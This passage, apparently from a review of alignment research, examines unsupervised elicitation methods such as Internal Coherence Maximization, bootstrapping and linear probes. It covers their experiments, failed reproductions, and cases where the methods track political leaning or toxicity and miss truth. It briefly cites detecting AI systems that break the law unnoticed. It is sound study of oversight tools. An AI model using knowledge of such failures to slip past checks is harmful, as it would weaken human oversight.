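ICM predicts each label from all the others, so two labels can support each other. Suppose a prompt contains two film reviews, and a model gives a probability of 0.98 to both having their ordinary labels, 0.018 to both having reversed labels, and 0.001 to each of the two mixed cases. The joint log-probability is −0.02 for the ordinary labels and −4.02 for the reversed ones, a gap of 4 nats. ICM instead adds up the log-probability of each label given the other, which comes to about −0.002 for the ordinary labels and −0.11 for the reversed ones. If one label is reversed, the other is very likely to be reversed too, so ICM's score hardly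 reflects how improbable it was that both would be reversed. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar objection in philosophy, that beliefs which only support each other are circular.

### An assistant trained without human preferences

In their most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM instead of human judgements to train a chat assistant. The base model behind Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned the model on these labels to make a reward model, which scores responses, and used the scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way with high-quality human labels.

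The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another in-house reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus. It may favour the same kinds of answers as the closely related Claude model that produced the labels, so the result would be more convincing if people or an unrelated model had judged the answers.

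An earlier version of the experiment, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, looked more favourable to ICM. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against the one trained with them, again according to an in-house judge. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% and the human-supervised one 72.2%.

With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, it was the reward model trained on human labels that did better on average. The difference came largely from two difficult parts of the test, on which most reward models performed close to chance. Wen and colleagues explain that ICM can only bring out what the model can already do. But when human labels were scarce, a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled pairs scored 6% higher than one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs.

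The pairs were too long to fit thousands of them in a prompt, so the researchers used a version of ICM that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. This version starts with the model's zero-shot labels and divides the examples into several groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the other groups and uses that copy to relabel the group. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the rest to fit.

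### Moral judgements

Moral judgement is even more a matter of opinion than helpfulness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to two collections of moral questions, using base models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families with 7 to 70 billion weights. On everyday judgements from the Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, at least 81% of ICM's labels matched the human ones for every model. ICM was more accurate than the post-trained versions of the models, even when they had human-labelled demonstrations in the prompt. Fine-tuning the base models on ICM's labels raised accuracy a little further.

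The gains on the other collection, ETHICS, varied with the type of question.

| Type of question | Model | Zero-shot | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

The utilitarian questions ask which of two similar experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the small gains to how hard it is to weigh consequences. The two smaller models began near chance, so they may also have had less latent ability to bring out. In both collections, accuracy means agreement with the people who supplied the answers. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, so a high score may show that the model knows the moral opinions common in those countries, but it is weak evidence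 of how the model would act.

A third test used 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "women should have the right to equal pay". The base models got about 12% of them wrong, the post-trained models about 10%, and ICM 4.1%. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But a model that answered "True" to every statement would make no errors, and mutual predictability favours such uniform answers. A fairer test would include rights that nobody has, such as a right to take a neighbour's car.

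## How much of the gain comes from consistency, and when does it fail?

ICM does several things at once, and any of them could explain its results. It shows the model examples of the task, feeds the model's own predictions back to it, repairs contradictions, and searches for labels that predict one another. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published tests of methods that leave out the search and use less compute. They used four of Wen and colleagues' tasks and the same Llama base models.

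They report how much of the benefit of golden labels each method recovers:

share recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (golden labels − zero-shot)

With random labels, this share is 1 minus the ratio that Yoo and colleagues calculated, so it measures the part of the benefit that does not depend on correct labels.

### Random labels on four tasks

Two demonstrations with random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with golden labels. That range cannot include the gender task, where random labels did worse than no demonstrations.

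| Task | Random labels against zero-shot | Random labels against golden ones |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | significantly better with one demonstration | within 1 point |
| GSM8K verification | about 10 points better with four | stop near 61%; golden ones reach about 68% with sixteen |
| TruthfulQA | about 13 points better with four | worse |
| Author's gender | significantly worse | worse |

On Alpaca, the model could apparently already recognise a helpful answer well enough, and the demonstrations only had to show what the task looked like. A difference of 2.5 points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the labels used as demonstrations. GSM8K verification is a better test because correct labels add about 7 points there.

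The gender task may differ because the model was already about 75% accurate without demonstrations. It had little to gain from seeing the format, so the main effect of random labels was probably to mislead it.

### Bootstrapping step by step

Bootstrapping replaces the random labels with the model's own predictions. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues used for prompting, it works like this:

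1. The model labels a random subset of the training examples without any demonstrations.
2. A program draws eight of these predictions, four True and four False, and puts them in a prompt as demonstrations.
3. The model uses such prompts to label a different subset.
4. The program draws 128 of the new predictions, again half True and half False, as demonstrations for the test questions.

This procedure never compares whole sets of labels or takes back an earlier prediction. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level with golden labels. GSM8K verification needed at least two rounds to improve much. Alpaca had almost no room for improvement, and on the gender task one round was enough to match golden labels. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most 1 or 2 points, and starting from random labels instead of zero-shot predictions made little difference.

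ICM might also benefit from labelling easy examples before hard ones, since its search rejects labels that lower the score too much. To imitate this, the researchers kept only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions out of 512. After one round, this helped on TruthfulQA, where confident predictions were much more accurate than average, but made little difference on GSM8K or Alpaca. After more rounds, this selection was not much better than choosing predictions at random.

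### What enforcing consistency adds

The other useful part was the logical rule. Suppose the model gives each of two statements about a pair of responses a truth score, which is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". "A is better than B" gets 0.9 and "B is better than A" gets 0.4. Both scores are above zero, so each statement would be labelled True if taken separately. The rule allows only one to be True, so the program labels the first True and the second False. If the model leans towards "True" regardless of the statement, comparing the two scores cancels this bias.

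On GSM8K, the rule can also correct several labels at once. Suppose four solutions to a problem end in 24, 24, 18 and 30, and have truth scores of 0.7, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.5. The program marks every solution with the top-scoring answer, 24, as True and the others as False. If 24 is right, all four labels are correct, whereas judging each solution separately would get two wrong. If the top-scoring answer is wrong, the rule marks every solution with that answer as True and any correct solutions as False.

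The researchers applied the rule only to training labels when they compared methods, because a user checking a single new answer has nothing to compare it with. Even without bootstrapping, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected by the rule almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, though not for TruthfulQA. Bootstrapping and the rule together closed 83 to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91 to 99% in fine-tuning.

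This success may come partly from the model's own labelling errors doing less harm than random ones. On GSM8K, random labels are 50% correct and give an accuracy of about 61%, while golden labels give about 68%. If accuracy rises in a straight line between the two, as in Yoo and colleagues' tests, each extra 10 points of label accuracy adds 1.4 points. Bootstrapping from labels that are 51% correct would then produce labels that are 61% correct, then 62.6%, and would settle just below 63%. Bootstrapping with the rule reached at least 65% on the same figures. The rule makes the labels more accurate, which explains some of the difference, but the kind of error may also matter. Wen and colleagues' comparison of ICM with equally accurate noisy labels also suggests that it does.

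### Is the search for mutual predictability necessary?

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and logical consistency are the most useful parts of ICM. Wen and colleagues instead credit mutual predictability and think logical consistency mainly prevents collapses.

The two teams removed different things, so both can be right about what they measured. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping also makes labels more mutually predictable, because the model chooses each new label using earlier ones. Their results show that a model can get most of the benefit without explicitly searching for mutual predictability, but not that mutual predictability is unimportant. Drawing equal numbers of True and False predictions also prevents the collapse that ICM needs the rule to avoid.

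Fabien Roger is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between separate camps. On the forum where Wen and colleagues announced ICM, a researcher supervising follow-up work wrote that its results had made him more sceptical that mutual predictability explained the gains. Another reader, who was replicating the method, found that consistency mattered much more than mutual predictability, as did words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that tell the model what to judge.

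### Problems with the original evidence

The prompts in the ICM code ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so in training text a separate space is mostly followed by a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, zero-shot accuracy rose a little and accuracy with random labels rose more, so the original baselines were probably too low. The space may also have lowered ICM's scores, but the researchers could not rerun ICM without it, so they compared baselines without the space to published ICM scores obtained with it.

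The gender task gave ICM its clearest result in prompting, but that result looks less impressive on their figures. They measured about 75% accuracy zero-shot and 78% with golden labels, whereas Wen and colleagues measured about 65% and 80%. They suspect the prompt format caused the difference but don't know. If golden labels add only 3 points, the model already showed nearly all of its ability without demonstrations, and matching golden labels was easy.

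The consistency rule could leak correct answers, as one TruthfulQA question shows. The question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same golden label, "false", so a model that knows London is a capital would also label Saint Petersburg correctly. The ICM paper describes a different rule, that two different answers cannot both be true, which would not leak answers in this way.

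Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models on labels from GPT-4o, a stronger post-trained model. The models trained on ICM's labels scored 9 points higher than these on TruthfulQA (90.9% against 81.9%), but only 2 to 3 points higher on the other three tasks. The larger gap on TruthfulQA is compatible with a leak. However, removing the rule made ICM only moderately worse there, so a leak probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

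A more practical objection is that the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 predictions, and labelling 2,048 takes at least 2 million. With the 70-billion-weight Llama, labelling 256 examples took hours on four H200 GPUs. Bootstrapping with up to 128 demonstrations labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes.

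The most serious problem is that Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's labels with the official code, and other researchers told them of similar trouble. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and then declined to 60%. Finding the peak requires correct labels, so stopping there would not be a fair remedy. The fall on Alpaca is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where Alpaca scores varied by only 0.7 points over three runs.

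The ICM team confirmed that the settings matched their own, but nobody seems to have publicly explained the collapse. In forum comments up to June 2026, Wen defends the general approach, saying it could work on tasks beyond human ability, but does not discuss the failed reproduction. One of the paper's own authors carried out the successful replication it reports. Until someone outside the team repeats the main results, the evidence for bootstrapping with a consistency rule is stronger than the evidence for ICM's search.

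### What 30,000 golden labels add

The experiments so far used about 2,000 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and fine-tuning on roughly 30,000 golden labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. Most of the unsupervised baselines gained nothing from the extra examples, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once, instead of renewing them during training, prevented this drop, but the methods that used demonstrations still did not improve with the larger set. The researchers did not test ICM at this size, where it might also fall behind golden labels.

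They suggest that long fine-tuning teaches the model something new, whereas short fine-tuning mostly elicits what it can already do. This would explain why adding more golden labels helps but adding more of the model's own labels does not. Random errors would partly average out over 30,000 examples, but a model that misunderstands a type of problem makes the same mistake each time. The result shows that matching golden labels on 2,000 examples is a weak test of the model's own labels, but because it comes from fine-tuning, it doesn't show what thousands of golden demonstrations would do in a prompt.

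### When another feature is more salient than truth

All of these tests favoured unsupervised methods, because the training sets were roughly balanced, every question had an objective answer, and no other feature of the examples stood out more than the intended one. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published experiments that removed these advantages one at a time.

They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. Most of their other methods were linear probes, which compute a truth score from the model's internal activity rather than from the word it would produce. The experimenter runs the model on a question followed by "Yes" and again followed by "No", then measures how far the two internal states differ along a chosen direction. Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis both find this direction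 without labels; principal component analysis picks the one along which the differences vary most. An "easy-to-hard" probe finds it using labels from a simple task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem and had it judge which was more correct. When they added a sentence in which a professor endorses one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 points. Most scores stayed within 5 points of the original when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

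They explain the order by salience, with the professor's opinion as the most salient feature. This is plausible, but they don't measure salience separately, so their evidence for this cause is the size of the loss itself. Trusting a professor is also usually reasonable, and without labels the model could not detect that these endorsements were random.

The LIAR dataset contains political statements from a fact-checking website. Whether a statement is factually correct is uncorrelated with whether it leans left or right. When the prompt was about whether a statement leaned left, every method classified statements by political leaning, as intended. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The exceptions were ensembles of probes, which add up the scores of many directions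 found by principal component analysis.

A similar test used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the probes' answers matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting answered the prompt's question here.

### Unbalanced training sets

Many real tasks involve looking for something rare. Canavan and colleagues built such a task from sequences of ten computer commands, where some sequences download and run malware. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which had never used those sequences, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight Llama but 0.67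 with the smaller one.

If bootstrapping always draws equal numbers of each label, as Shrivastava and colleagues' version does, it introduces errors when nearly all the true labels are the same. The balance protects against giving every example the same label. But a subset of 512 sequences of which 1% are malicious contains only about five malicious ones. A prompt with 128 demonstrations needs 64 labelled "malicious", so at least 59 of those labels must be wrong.

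Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, probes trained without labels did worse when all the training solutions were correct, but did as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong. The researchers found this surprising and do not explain it. The malware task was hard for unsupervised methods even with a balanced training set, and the researchers attribute this partly to salient features such as length.

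### Questions without a factual answer

A good method should be unsure when a question has no correct answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They gave the 70-billion-weight Llama both kinds of statement, and wanted extreme truth scores for the mathematics and middling ones for the politics. Their measure compares the spread of the two sets of scores:

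relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, and Var and μ are the variance and average of each set. Suppose the mathematics scores have a variance of 4. If the political scores have the same average, relative confidence is 50% when their variance is also 4 and 94% when it is 0.25. If their variance is 4 but their average is 4 points away, relative confidence falls to 25%, because the method then mostly distinguishes politics from mathematics.

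Every method without golden labels scored below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the same experiments, reports that some probes failed because they had learned to separate the two subjects. Bootstrapped prompting judged the mathematics well but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

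The table compares bootstrapped prompting with the probes.

| Test | Bootstrapped prompting | Probes without golden labels |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR, asked about factual correctness | follows political leaning | follow political leaning, except some ensembles |
| Civil Comments, asked about sexual explicitness | follows explicitness | follow toxicity at least as much |
| Commands, 99–100% safe in training | AUROC of 0.75 or less | 0.75 or less, except the easy-to-hard probe |
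| Mathematics mixed with politics | overconfident about politics | overconfident, or separate the two subjects |

Bootstrapped prompting has an advantage over a probe because the model itself answers the question, so the prompt's instructions can influence every label. That may have been enough on Civil Comments, but it was not enough on LIAR, where the prompt was just as explicit. The political opinions were a harder test because the prompt offered no way to call a claim undecidable. For comparison, the researchers gave the model golden demonstrations that labelled such claims "indeterminate", but an unsupervised method would have to discover that category without them.

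### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

A set of labels can be fully coherent and still follow a concept other than the intended one. One example is the rule that liberal answers are True and conservative ones are False. It contradicts no logical constraint, and a model that recognises political leaning can predict each label from the others.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already proved a version of this for contrast-consistent search. That method looks for a classifier that gives confident and opposite verdicts on a question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No". A classifier can meet this requirement perfectly using any feature of the question, such as whether it mentions the sun, by accepting "Yes" when the feature is present and "No" when it is absent, regardless of which answer is true. In their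 experiments, unsupervised methods picked out other prominent features instead of the model's knowledge.

Wen and colleagues cite this problem and present mutual predictability as the solution. It does narrow the choice by favouring concepts the model can recognise over arbitrary ones, but among those it favours the one the model can predict most easily. Suppose a model can predict the political leaning of each LIAR statement from the other labels with a probability of 0.95, and its factual correctness with a probability of 0.7. For 100 statements, the sum of log-probabilities is −5 for labels that follow leaning and −36 for correct ones. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM would score the wrong set much higher. These probabilities are invented, and the claim that ICM would fail on LIAR is an inference that has yet to be confirmed by a test of ICM itself. A more thorough search would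 not help in such a case, because the wrong labels have the better score.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies with probes. One combines an unsupervised method with labels from an easier task, in the hope that the easy labels will rule out irrelevant concepts. The other combines many probes, in case only some have found the right concept. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. For example, the ensembles that resisted political leaning on LIAR still tracked toxicity on Civil Comments.

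A few trustworthy labels would often expose the problem. Political leaning and factual correctness are uncorrelated in LIAR, so labels that follow leaning should be right about half the time, and checking even twenty statements would probably raise suspicion. Checking is hardest on the tasks that motivate unsupervised methods, where people cannot judge the answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways no human would notice, where a method could fail unnoticed until the damage was done. Human checks might also fail if people share a false belief that is salient to the model, because labels that follow the belief would be coherent and the checkers would agree with them.
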